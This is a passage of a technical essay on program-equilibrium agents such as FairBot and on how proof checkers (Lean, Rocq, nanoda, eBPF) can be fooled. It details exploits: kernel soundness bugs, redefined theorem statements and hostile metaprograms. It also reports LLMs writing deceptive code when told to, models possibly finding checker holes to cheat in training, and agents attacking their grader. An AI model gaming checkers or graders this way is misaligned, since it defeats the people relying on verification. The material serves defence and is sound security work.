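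A syntax tree makes an exemption easier to define. The check can ignore the body of one named function and require everything else to match, without counting spaces. It would still reject a program with renamed variables or reordered cases. It could also accept programs that behave differently if they read their own source text, as CloneBot did. Vanilla_cabs had suggested that members put their names in a comment in the payload so that two payloads would never tie.

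Forbidding free sections altogether is safest, since every accepted program then contains only code that the group has agreed on. Under that rule, CloneBot's members would have lost their tie-breaker and the individual contest after round 90, which was part of the reason to join. Two of the clones also put code phrases in their payloads, without the group's agreement, so that they could recognize each other and keep cooperating after the pact ended. The check accepted these payloads, and the second alliance failed to start only because the clones died out early.

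### Searching for words

Some agents only look for particular words or characters, as the last-place entry in 2013 did. This requires no parsing but is easy to evade. A commenter on the 2020 rules pointed out that a program can assemble the name of a forbidden function from fragments while it runs, and MeasureBot, a hostile entry in that tournament, assembled one telltale word this way. A password that marks friends is no better in a game with open source code, since anyone writing an opponent can copy it after seeing it.

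A filter that permits only a few harmless features is harder to evade than one that searches for dangerous words. Multicore's simulator ran only opponents with at most two opening parentheses in their source, which was enough to define a bot's two required functions but left none for calling anything dangerous. The rule also excluded a harmless bot that alternated 2 and 3, because its author had added an optional pair of parentheses. Another participant proposed banning imports, names with double underscores and a few built-in functions, and perhaps all text strings, since a simple bot hardly needs them.

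### Language models as readers of code

A language model can try to work out what a program does without looking for fixed words. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right in 88% of cases after they removed comments and class names, and in 84% after they also replaced all other names with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that involve chance. In a second experiment, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other, and rewrote them over ten rounds. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the model relied on the history of play. Only models told to deceive wrote misleading code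 with any frequency. One planned to use a function with "naive" in its name to hide a routine that predicted its opponent's next move. The deceivers did not substantially outscore their opponents. Newer models probably read code better than these did. But the accuracy figures don't show how a model would fare against someone like Multicore, because the 239 strategies came from a public library whose contributors had no reason to mislead a reader.

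## What a proof-based recognizer guarantees, and on what condition

A language model that reads code offers only an error rate, which somebody like Multicore can try to raise. FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, has a guarantee that holds against every possible opponent. The derivation is short, but it assumes, among other things, that the formal system is sound and the proof checker is correct.

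### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

Barasz and colleagues call an agent unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if its formal system proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If that system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent does cooperate. They use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by encoding source code as numbers. Critch and colleagues prove the same result for the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. The result holds for any limit, since a low limit only makes FairBot miss proofs.

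Against opponents that halt, FairBot needs Peano Arithmetic only to be consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction. This is a slightly weaker condition than soundness. Suppose an opponent halts and returns D. Peano Arithmetic can prove each step of a finite computation, so it proves that the opponent returns D. If it also proved that the opponent returns C, it would be inconsistent.

Consistency alone does not protect a FairBot against opponents that run forever. Barasz and colleagues mention the system formed by adding to Peano Arithmetic the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic will find one. If the program is written to return C when it finds one, a FairBot using this system cooperates with it, even though the program never returns a move.

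### How two FairBots come to cooperate

A program that always defects can't be exploited either, so FairBot is useful only if it also cooperates with some programs. Two FairBots do cooperate with each other, although each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

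Barasz and colleagues derive whether two FairBots with different code cooperate. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first", and write □A for "A is provable".

1. The programs' code gives □A → B and □B → A, because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
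4. Lines 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Löb's theorem turns a proof of "if P is provable, then P is true" into a proof of P. It uses a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose the system proves L. Then it also proves "if L is provable, then P". It can verify its proof of L, so it proves "L is provable", and from these two it proves P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. So if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves L, and P follows. Critch proved the version for proofs of limited length.

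Löb's theorem also prevents FairBot from proving that its own formal system is reliable. Because 0 = 1 is false, the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to the system's consistency. If the system could prove that statement, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. FairBot's programmer has to trust the system or justify it in a stronger one, which also has to be trusted.

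*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation and assumes soundness to conclude that both programs cooperate. The conclusion doesn't need that assumption, because once a proof exists, each program finds it and returns C. Soundness matters only against defectors, so a thousand games in which FairBots cooperate with each other would be no evidence that their proof machinery is sound.

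### From "provable" to "the checker returned yes"

FairBot's code cannot test whether a statement is provable. It passes texts to a checker and returns C if the checker returns yes. With that substitution, the argument that nobody can exploit FairBot has more steps, and four of them can fail:

| Step | What it relies on | The fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot returned C, so the checker accepted some text as a proof. | FairBot's own code | – |
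| The text is a valid proof. | The checker | A bug makes the checker accept an invalid proof. |
| The proved statement is true. | The axioms and rules of the theory | The theory is inconsistent, or one of its axioms is false. |
| The statement means "the opponent cooperates with FairBot". | The definitions in the statement | The proof is valid but proves something else. |
| The opponent returns C in the game. | The formal model of how programs run | The real program behaves differently from the model. |

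If a bug makes the checker reject some valid proofs, FairBot loses some cooperation but stays safe. If a bug makes the checker accept an invalid proof, none of the table's other claims follow.

In most software, a bug affects only the inputs that trigger it. In a proof checker, one accepted proof of a contradiction, which logicians write as False, makes every other statement provable as well. Suppose a bug lets through a proof of 0 = 1, and take DefectBot, the program that always defects:

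1. 0 = 1. (The checker accepts this because of the bug.)
2. 0 = 1, or DefectBot cooperates. (An "or" statement needs only one true half.)
3. 0 is not equal to 1. (This is an ordinary theorem.)
4. DefectBot cooperates. (Line 3 rules out the first half of line 2.)

The original error can be unrelated to cooperation. A wrong answer to some finite calculation is enough if the checker lets later lines of the proof use it, because the theory also proves the right answer, and the two contradict each other.

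The checker described in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) lets its owner declare the rules of a logic one by one. The paper shows that a single bad declaration can be enough to prove False in one line, as when the owner declares a constant that counts as a proof of any formula.

Requiring more proofs does not protect an agent whose checker accepts a proof of False. Barasz and colleagues designed a stricter agent, PrudentBot, to avoid wasting cooperation on programs that cooperate with everyone. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. With a flawed checker, PrudentBot can prove both conditions for every opponent, so it cooperates with all of them.

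### Searching for a proof or checking a supplied one

FairBot searches every text up to its length limit, including any that trigger a bug in the proof checker. If a false proof of "the opponent cooperates" fits within the limit, FairBot finds it and cooperates with a defector, even if the defector's author knew nothing about the bug. FairBot's author could easily notice this by testing it against DefectBot.

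Exhaustive search is too slow for real use, since an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰ texts of ten characters. Critch and colleagues expect real agents to guide their search with heuristics, and whether such a search runs into a bug in the checker depends on the heuristics. A method tuned to produce whatever the checker accepts could well find one. The reference manual for Lean distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs to mislead the user. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

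The alternative is to have the opponent supply a proof certificate:

```
CertificateBot(opponent, certificate):
    if checker_accepts(certificate, "opponent cooperates with CertificateBot"):
        return C
    return D
```

This agent does no searching, so it can accept proofs far longer than any it could find. But the opponent's author chooses the exact text that goes into the checker. If the checker is public, an attacker can study it for months, try candidate certificates on a private copy, and enter the game only when one works. Testing the agent against DefectBot would not reveal a flaw in the checker, because DefectBot supplies no certificate. An agent that searches for proofs gives an attacker less control, although the opponent's source code is still part of the statement to prove and can influence the search.

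Certificates are therefore the more practical design, and also the one that most needs a checker built to withstand attack.

### Proof-carrying code and a false axiom

The certificate design comes from work on running strangers' programs safely. In 1996 Necula and Lee proposed that an operating system publish a safety policy and accept programs that arrive with a formal proof of compliance. They tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. The system checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the program at full speed without further checks. The program's author had to do the harder work of producing the proof.

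Necula worked out the theory in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The method needs no signatures and no trust in the author. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, validation usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe. According to Necula, the recipient has to trust only the simple checking algorithm and the soundness of the safety policy.

The safety policy was a weak point. Special J, a compiler from Cedilla Systems, translated Java into machine code with accompanying proofs. Its proof rules described Java's types directly, and the recipient of the code took those rules as axioms. Christopher League, working with Zhong Shao and Valery Trifonov at Yale, found that one axiom was false. League (2002) reports in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* that the error had gone undetected for more than three years.

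The false axiom concerned method calls. A Java object carries a table of its methods, and each method is meant to be called on the object whose table it came from. Special J's rules let a program call a method from one object's table on a different object. The two objects could store different things in the same place, so the method might treat an ordinary number as a memory address. A hostile program could choose that number and so write to memory it was not allowed to access. The checker worked correctly and the proofs followed the rules, so a more careful review of the checker's code would not have helped.

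An agent's author might take a similar shortcut by adding the axiom "a program whose return statements all return C will cooperate", which is false for a program that crashes or never finishes.

*A Gradual Approach to a More Trustworthy, Yet Scalable, Proof-Carrying Code* (Schneck and Necula, 2002) proposed proving such rules sound instead of trusting them. Appel and colleagues started from a description of the processor, so anyone who wanted to use a rule about Java's types had to derive it first. Their system required trust in fewer than 2,700 lines of code and definitions, compared with 36,000 for Special J. They cite a finding that early Java-enabled browsers had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. That rate would imply about a dozen bugs in Special J's trusted code and one in that of Appel's system, though a carefully built proof checker may do better than a 1990s browser.

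### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The safety specification in Appel and colleagues' system is 1,865 lines long, more than everything else in the system combined. They had to count it as trusted because an accurate checker is no use if it checks the wrong theorem. The recipient must therefore supply the axioms, the theorem statement, and every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly. The other side may supply only the proof and any definitions that appear solely inside it.

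Consider an agent that ignores this rule. It asks for a file containing a proved theorem called "cooperates(Opponent, Agent)", and a defector sends this:

```
definition cooperates(p, q):   p(q) = C  or  p(q) = D
theorem    cooperates(Opponent, Agent)
proof      Opponent(Agent) = D, so the second half is true.
```

The opponent's author redefined "cooperates" to mean returning either move, so the agent accepts the file, cooperates and gets 0. This happens even though the theorem is true, the proof is valid, the checker has no bug and the theory is sound.

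A careful reader would notice that definition, but an attacker can hide the substitution better. For example, "opponent" might refer to a harmless program other than the one playing, the name C might stand for the move D, or the theorem might promise cooperation only with agents whose source code is empty. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement.

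The remedy is for the agent to write the statement itself, using its own definition of cooperation, its own source code, and the exact file that the game will run. It then accepts only a certificate that proves that statement. In Necula's design, the recipient likewise uses the program to compute the condition that the proof must establish, even though the program's author has already computed it.

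An agent can also search for a proof of the wrong statement because of a bug, without any attack. Suppose a programmer writing FairBot accidentally swaps the two names, so that the program looks for a proof that FairBot cooperates with the opponent. FairBot then cooperates whenever "FairBot cooperates with the opponent" is provable, so by Löb's theorem that statement is provable, whoever the opponent is. If the limit on proof length is large enough, FairBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

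### A model that leaves something out

A proof about a program is a proof about a formal model of how programs in its language run. Researchers had proved several times that Java's type system was sound. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) then presented short programs that could turn a value of any type into any other type without an explicit conversion, using a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 12 years. The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered simplified versions of Java that left out null, the value that stands for a missing object, and the new programs relied on null. The Java Virtual Machine, which runs the compiled programs, remained safe because it did not depend on the faulty part of the type system.

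Program games allow many such mismatches, and the simplest involves time. Suppose the agent's model ignores running time, and an opponent provably returns C but takes eleven seconds, which exceeds the 2013 tournament's limit. Under that tournament's scoring, an agent that cooperated would get 0 and the opponent 2, although the checker had accepted a valid proof of a true statement about the model. The opponent would earn no more than by cooperating within the limit, but it would deprive a rival of 2 points.

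Most models will be incomplete, so the agent needs a rule for programs that they don't cover. Appel and colleagues modelled only part of their processor's instruction set and had the safety policy treat every other instruction as illegal. An agent could likewise reject any program that uses a language feature missing from its model, though it would wrongly reject some programs. This rule protects the agent only from omissions its author knows about. It would not have helped with the clock, because every line of the slow program could use features that the model describes correctly.

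## Soundness bugs found in real proof checkers

A defector that gets a proof of False past FairBot's checker can also "prove" that it cooperates. Soundness bugs that allow this used to be found so rarely that most users could ignore them. In 2026, AI models turned out to be very good at finding them, and more than fifteen were found in checkers for Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, two widely used proof assistants. A proof assistant is software for writing formal proofs, and its built-in checker is called the kernel.

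Lean users can also check a proof with an independent kernel. Chris Bailey wrote the main one, nanoda, in Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself.

### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, to look for soundness bugs in several kernels. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Seven was a lot for Rocq, which had averaged one critical bug a year according to *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020).

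The four kernels can't be ranked by these counts, because the model got better tips for some than for others. The model's failure to find bugs in Lean's official kernel was also weak evidence that it had none. By the end of August, people working with newer models had found at least six bugs in that kernel.

### Source files and export files

Whether an opponent can use a given bug depends on what the agent lets the opponent send. A Lean author writes a source file, and a large program called the elaborator translates it into the fully explicit form that the kernel checks. The source file may contain code that changes the translation, which Lean users call metaprogramming. *Can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post signed Max and Thomas, explains that such code can redefine what the word "theorem" does, replace the parser, or write to the disk.

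An agent that elaborates an opponent's source file in its own process is running the opponent's code. The opponent can then interfere with the host directly, without a soundness bug.

The safer option is to accept only an export file, a list of finished definitions and proofs that contains nothing executable. The agent loads the file into a fresh process, where a kernel checks it. Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, works this way. An opponent can then exploit only bugs that still work after the proof has been exported. The Lean developers labelled many of the 2026 bugs by whether they still work after export.

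### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1, as in 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The project contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

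The proof was a stunt that Kumar used, according to Max and Thomas, to promote a company whose product relies on Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped write and verify. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the project to a small proof of False and reported the bug. The Lean team proposed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day, according to Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura. The explanation below follows his *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

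The bug concerned inductive types, which are data types that an author defines by listing the ways to build a value. A type can have parameters. For example, "list of numbers" and "list of names" are both lists, with different parameters. A type can also be nested, meaning that its values hold more values of the same type inside another container, as a folder contains a list of folders.

Lean's kernel handles a nested type by generating a helper type for the container. In this simplified example, `Box` has two parameters, but only the first affects what a box holds:

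```
Box(A, x)  =  a container holding one A      (x is never stored)
Tree       =  a leaf, or a Box(Tree, ???)
TreeBox    =  a container holding one Tree   (generated by the kernel)
```

The kernel generated `TreeBox` and checked it instead of `Box(Tree, ???)`. `TreeBox` omits the second parameter, so the kernel never checked what the author had written for `???`. De Moura calls such a parameter a phantom.

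Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of it as a value of that type, so checking a proof means checking that a value has the right type. An unchecked expression is dangerous because, if it has the wrong type, an attacker can use it to build a value of type False that the kernel accepts, even though False should have no values.

Nanoda did check the expression in that position. It had a different bug, in the way it handled projections, the expressions that read one field out of a record. A projection names the type of record it reads, and nanoda did not verify the name. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file hid an expression in the place that the official kernel skipped, and chose one that the old nanoda would wrongly approve:

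| Checker | What it did with the hidden expression | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Did not check it | Accepted the proof |
| nanoda, one week old | Checked it, but not the name of the record type | Accepted the proof |
| nanoda, up to date | Checked it, including the name | Rejects it |
| lean4lean | Handled nested types with code copied from the official kernel's design | Had the same bug as the official kernel |

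Kumar thinks the two bugs surfaced so close together by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

The case divided people on the value of a second checker. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. De Moura points out that the attack needed two unrelated bugs and would have failed against an up-to-date nanoda. Both are right about July, but De Moura's point depends on the second checker being up to date, and an autonomous agent's may not be. The agent's author might install two checkers once and never update them. Attackers could then learn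 from every public bug report how to defeat one of them, and a fix that takes the developers an hour would not protect the agent's outdated copy.

### Why Lean's developers kept metaprogramming

An ordinary source file could not trigger the Collatz bug, because the elaborator also checks types and would have reported the error. Kumar used a metaprogram to send the faulty definition straight to the kernel. Some participants in the discussion therefore proposed restricting metaprogramming.

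De Moura rejected this because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled library files directly or change the program's memory, and neither route passes through the elaborator, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself. VulnCheck, which catalogues software flaws, notes in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) that the faulty definition entered by the ordinary route with kernel checking at its maximum, so a stricter setting would not have helped.

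Also, only the person making the file needed to run the metaprogram. Once the faulty definition existed, the attacker could export it and send the victim plain data. The Lean release notes for the fix confirm that the bug worked even against users of comparator. An agent that accepted only export files and checked them with the official kernel would have cooperated with anyone who sent it a version of Kumar's file ending in "the opponent cooperates".

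The project fooled the checker, but Max and Thomas report that everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that it cheated. An agent that acts on the checker's answer has no reviewer to catch the cheating.

### Bugs that AI models found in July and August

Three days before Kumar's project appeared, Patrick Hulin had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find another soundness bug. Lean lets authors declare a definition "opaque", which hides its content from later reasoning. The kernel did not check whether the hidden content referred to undefined variables. According to the Lean release notes of July 22, an attacker could exploit this only with hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already get a bad proof accepted by more direct means.

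After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes. The Lean team made six repairs in response. The Lean release notes of August 10 list three as fixes for soundness problems and a fourth as a possible one. Only one of these problems could affect users of comparator. Lean uses universe levels to keep statements apart from ordinary data, and the kernel did not detect that some complicated level expressions could simplify to the level of statements. Nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam found.

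The next release, on August 21, fixed deeper problems, and de Moura published a second postmortem three days later. The Lean release notes describe two soundness bugs in detail.

One also fooled nanoda. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, because it matters only that a proof exists. The kernel must therefore stop anyone from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise someone could prove a statement in two ways, store 0 in one proof and 1 in the other, and conclude that 0 = 1. Before allowing a field to be read, the kernel called a function to check whether the value was a proof. When the function could not decide, it returned "no", and the kernel skipped the safeguard. The repaired function rejects the expression in that case. The developers then found an old copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the kernel and corrected it separately.

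The other bug was in how the kernel reused earlier equality checks. A kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Lean's test never declares different expressions equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize equal ones. To avoid repeating work, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it would then declare *a* equal to *c*, even though a direct comparison might have failed. The result of a check therefore depended on which checks the kernel had already run.

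The extra answers were correct, but other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same answer every time. A crafted input used the inconsistency to make the kernel build an induction rule whose stated type did not match what the rule computed, and derived False from the mismatch. Selsam reported the problem, and an OpenAI agent turned it into two different exploits, both of which Nanoda rejects. The fix was to store only the exact pairs that the kernel had compared.

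The same release replaced an outdated version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using 6.1.2. Nobody has described a proof of False that uses such an error, but a single wrong result would be enough to build one. The kernel now also rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit.

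Another repair was to Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory for every Lean program, including the kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could create so many references that the counter overflowed. The runtime would then free memory that the kernel was still using, and the attacker could use the resulting corruption to prove False. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so it wasn't vulnerable.

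### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

In September the security company Trail of Bits described a bug outside the kernel. Its staff found it with GPT-5.6 while trying out a new code review method, and used the bug to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Anthropic had recently announced a genuine 13-million-line formal proof of the theorem.

The flaw was in a function that extracts part of a text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that, for a request for one byte at an extremely high position, Lean's logical definition of the function returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original text. This is another form of parser differential. An attacker can exploit it by proving logically that the result is empty and proving by running the compiled code that it is not, which yields a contradiction.

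Lean does not normally count the output of compiled code as proof, but an author can allow it with the command `native_decide`, which saves a great deal of time on long calculations. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that the command extends trust from the kernel to the entire compiler, and that earlier compiler bugs also led to proofs of False.

Each use of `native_decide` adds an axiom, and Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth added by `native_decide`. An agent that accepts only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. It would also reject honest opponents that used `native_decide`, but they can see the rule in the agent's source and avoid the command.

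The Lean developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, but they needed five days to make the two versions of the function agree.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* gives another example of a bug outside the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command that searches for a suitable theorem could report success even though no theorem had gone through normal kernel checking. An agent that checked only for error messages would have accepted an unproved claim. Such an agent should instead look up the finished theorem and its axioms.

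### Which bugs an opponent could use

The table sorts the main Lean bugs of 2026 by their location. In the third column, the plain "yes" and "no" entries come from Lean's release notes, and the other entries follow from how each bug works.

| Where the bug sat | What went wrong | Could an export file alone exploit it? | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core rules | Kernel did not check a phantom parameter (Collatz) | Yes | Only an up-to-date copy |
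| Core rules | Kernel misjudged some universe levels | Yes | Yes |
| Core rules | Failed test for proofs counted as "no" | Very probably, since nanoda accepted the same proof | No |
| Core rules | Hidden definitions could contain undefined variables | No | Does not arise |
| Speed-up code | Remembered equalities gave inconsistent answers | Probably | Yes |
| Speed-up code | Old arithmetic library miscalculated | Probably, though nobody has shown it | Yes, because it does not use that library |
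| Runtime | Reference counter overflowed | Possibly, on a machine with enough memory | Yes, because it does not use Lean's runtime |
| Compiled code | Text function disagreed with its definition | Only if the agent accepts the extra axiom | Does not arise without that axiom |
| Code run while the proof is built | Metaprograms can change the host directly | No | Does not arise |

Refusing source files prevents the bug in the last row and the hidden-definition bug, and accepting only a strict list of axioms prevents the compiled-code bug. Both rules have few drawbacks, but neither prevents bugs in the core rules, where the worst ones were found. Two of those core-rule bugs also got a false proof past some version of nanoda.

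Most of the dangerous bugs involved features that a proof about a simple program may never need, such as nested types or enormous numbers. An agent's author could make it reject certificates that use them. This follows the advice from language-theoretic security to keep the input language weak, and would probably have stopped the Collatz file. It would also exclude many honest certificates, since large proofs rely on libraries full of such features.

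### Whether anyone has attacked a checker in earnest

All the known exploits came from researchers, companies reporting flaws, or people seeking publicity. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, and he describes the finds as a short spike. But during the Collatz episode, de Moura wrote "This is going to keep happening" in a comment reproduced on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

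There is some reason to side with de Moura. AI companies train models to write Lean proofs and reward them when the checker accepts the proofs, which also rewards models for finding holes in the checker. Max points out that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's models found all their bugs on request or found some while trying to cheat in training. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that in the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, the agents first attacked the program grading them.

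Max and Thomas have bet $256 on how this develops. Max expects that within a year an AI-written proof of an important result will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users before somebody finds the flaw. Thomas also expects AI systems to find and exploit more bugs, but he thinks experts will notice because a faulty definition tends to look wrong when checked another way. The one in the Collatz file causes an error when someone writes it back out as ordinary source code and elaborates it again. This test can be automated, so an agent could use it too.

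The bet is about fooling experts for two days, but an opponent in a program game only has to fool software long enough for it to return a move.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux has checked untrusted programs for years without requiring a certificate. Its eBPF feature runs user-supplied programs in the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. Unlike Necula and Lee's packet filters, these programs come without proofs, so a component called the verifier analyses each one before it runs and rejects it unless the analysis shows that it is safe.

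The verifier follows each path through the program, one instruction at a time, without executing anything. At every step it records what kind of value each variable could hold and in what range. Take a table with 16 entries, numbered from 0, and an index that cannot be negative:

```
if index > 15: stop
return table[index]
```

After the first line, the verifier records that the index is between 0 and 15, so it allows the second line. Without the first line, it would reject the program because the second line could read memory outside the table.

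Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row give 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. The verifier saves time by skipping the rest of a path when it reaches a point that it has already approved under conditions at least as broad. It also stops after examining one million instructions in total, counting an instruction each time a path passes through it, and rejects the program even if it is safe. Programmers regularly have to rewrite correct code to stay under the limit.

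The skipping has caused soundness flaws. In CVE-2023-2163, the verifier wrongly treated some paths as already covered and approved unsafe programs. An attacker could use such a program to read and write the operating system's memory and take over the machine. Google researchers found the flaw with Buzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of eBPF programs and tests whether the ones that pass behave as the verifier predicted. The faulty code, like Lean's remembered equalities, was there only to avoid repeated work.

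Sun and Su (2024) tested the verifier more systematically in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*. They took programs that the verifier had approved, recorded the values that occurred when the programs ran, and added checks for whether the verifier's ranges included those values. If a range left out a value that had occurred, the verifier's reasoning was wrong. Within one month they found 15 previously unknown bugs, two of which would have let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. Many people had already reviewed and tested this code because the security of Linux depends on it.

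Linux distributions now commonly let only administrators load eBPF programs, so they no longer rely on the verifier alone to stop hostile programs. Developers are also adding runtime checks. *Adding KASAN support to eBPF* (Lothoré, 2026) describes work to extend KASAN, an existing memory checker, to eBPF programs so that it reports faulty memory accesses as they happen. KASAN slows programs noticeably, and its general version reserves an eighth of the machine's memory.

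An agent could use the verifier's method and accept any opponent whose code ends in "return C" on every path. This check would be quick and need no certificate, but it would recognize mainly programs that cooperate with everyone. FairBot has a path that ends in "return D". To accept FairBot, the agent would have to show that FairBot never takes that path against it, which requires reasoning about what FairBot's own proof search will find.

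## Verified checkers and second opinions

To cooperate with programs like FairBot, an agent has to accept proofs from strangers, so its proof checker must withstand attacks by people who have studied it for flaws. The agent's author can separate the checker from the opponent's code, require several checkers to agree, or use a checker that has been proved correct. Lean users can now combine these defences, but some attacks remain possible.

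### Comparator

The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, built comparator for competitions in which language models solve mathematics problems. The person who wants to be convinced writes a "challenge" file that contains the theorem and a placeholder for its proof. The other side sends a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package registry, comparator then works as follows:

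1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep code from affecting the rest of the machine, and exports the result as inert text.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. If the solution contains a hostile metaprogram, this is where it runs.
3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem is the same in both exports.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the challenger's list.
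5. It passes the exported solution to Lean's official kernel and, if the user asks for it, to nanoda.

The third step defeats the defector who redefined "cooperates" to mean returning either move, because the agent writes the challenge using its own definition.

The guarantee holds only if the sandbox works and the user runs comparator without administrator rights. The user must also not have compiled the solution earlier, because hostile code could already have altered the challenge file. The recommended command works around a known weakness in the sandboxing tool that Linux 7.1 will fix. The sandbox restricts writing much more than reading, so code in the solution can read the entire file system. An agent could avoid running such code by asking for a finished export file, but it would still have to compare the definitions and axioms.

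Comparator also lets a challenger leave a definition for the other side to fill in, and its documentation warns that somebody must review the result. If a challenger asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, hoping for "true" or "false", the solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself. An agent might make the same mistake by asking for a proof that the opponent cooperates whenever some condition holds and letting the opponent choose the condition, because a defector would choose one that never holds.

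None of these steps helps if the kernel itself accepts a false proof, as it did in the Collatz case.

### Two checkers and the assumption of independence

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of having a usable bug in any given checker. If the agent requires two checkers to both accept, and they fail independently, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one time in 400 instead of one in 20. If an attacker who has a bug in the first checker instead has a 20% chance of having one in the second, the probability is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, four times as high. Accepting when any one of several checkers accepts makes the attacker more likely to succeed than using a single checker.

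In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification to decide whether radar data justified launching an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. Twenty-three programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students had trouble with the same parts of the problem, such as angles between points that lie on one line.

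Proof checkers also have parts that everyone finds hard to get right, such as nested types and the rule that keeps proofs apart from data. Because of one of the August bugs in that rule, both the official kernel and nanoda accepted an invalid proof.

Even if two checkers failed independently, multiplying their failure rates would overstate the protection an agent gets from using both. The product estimates how often both would fail on the same random file, but an attacker can build a file that combines unrelated bugs, as Kumar did in the Collatz case. With a second checker, the attacker has to find another bug. That may take considerable effort, but it has no fixed probability, and it gets easier as AI models get better at finding bugs.

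### The Lean Kernel Arena

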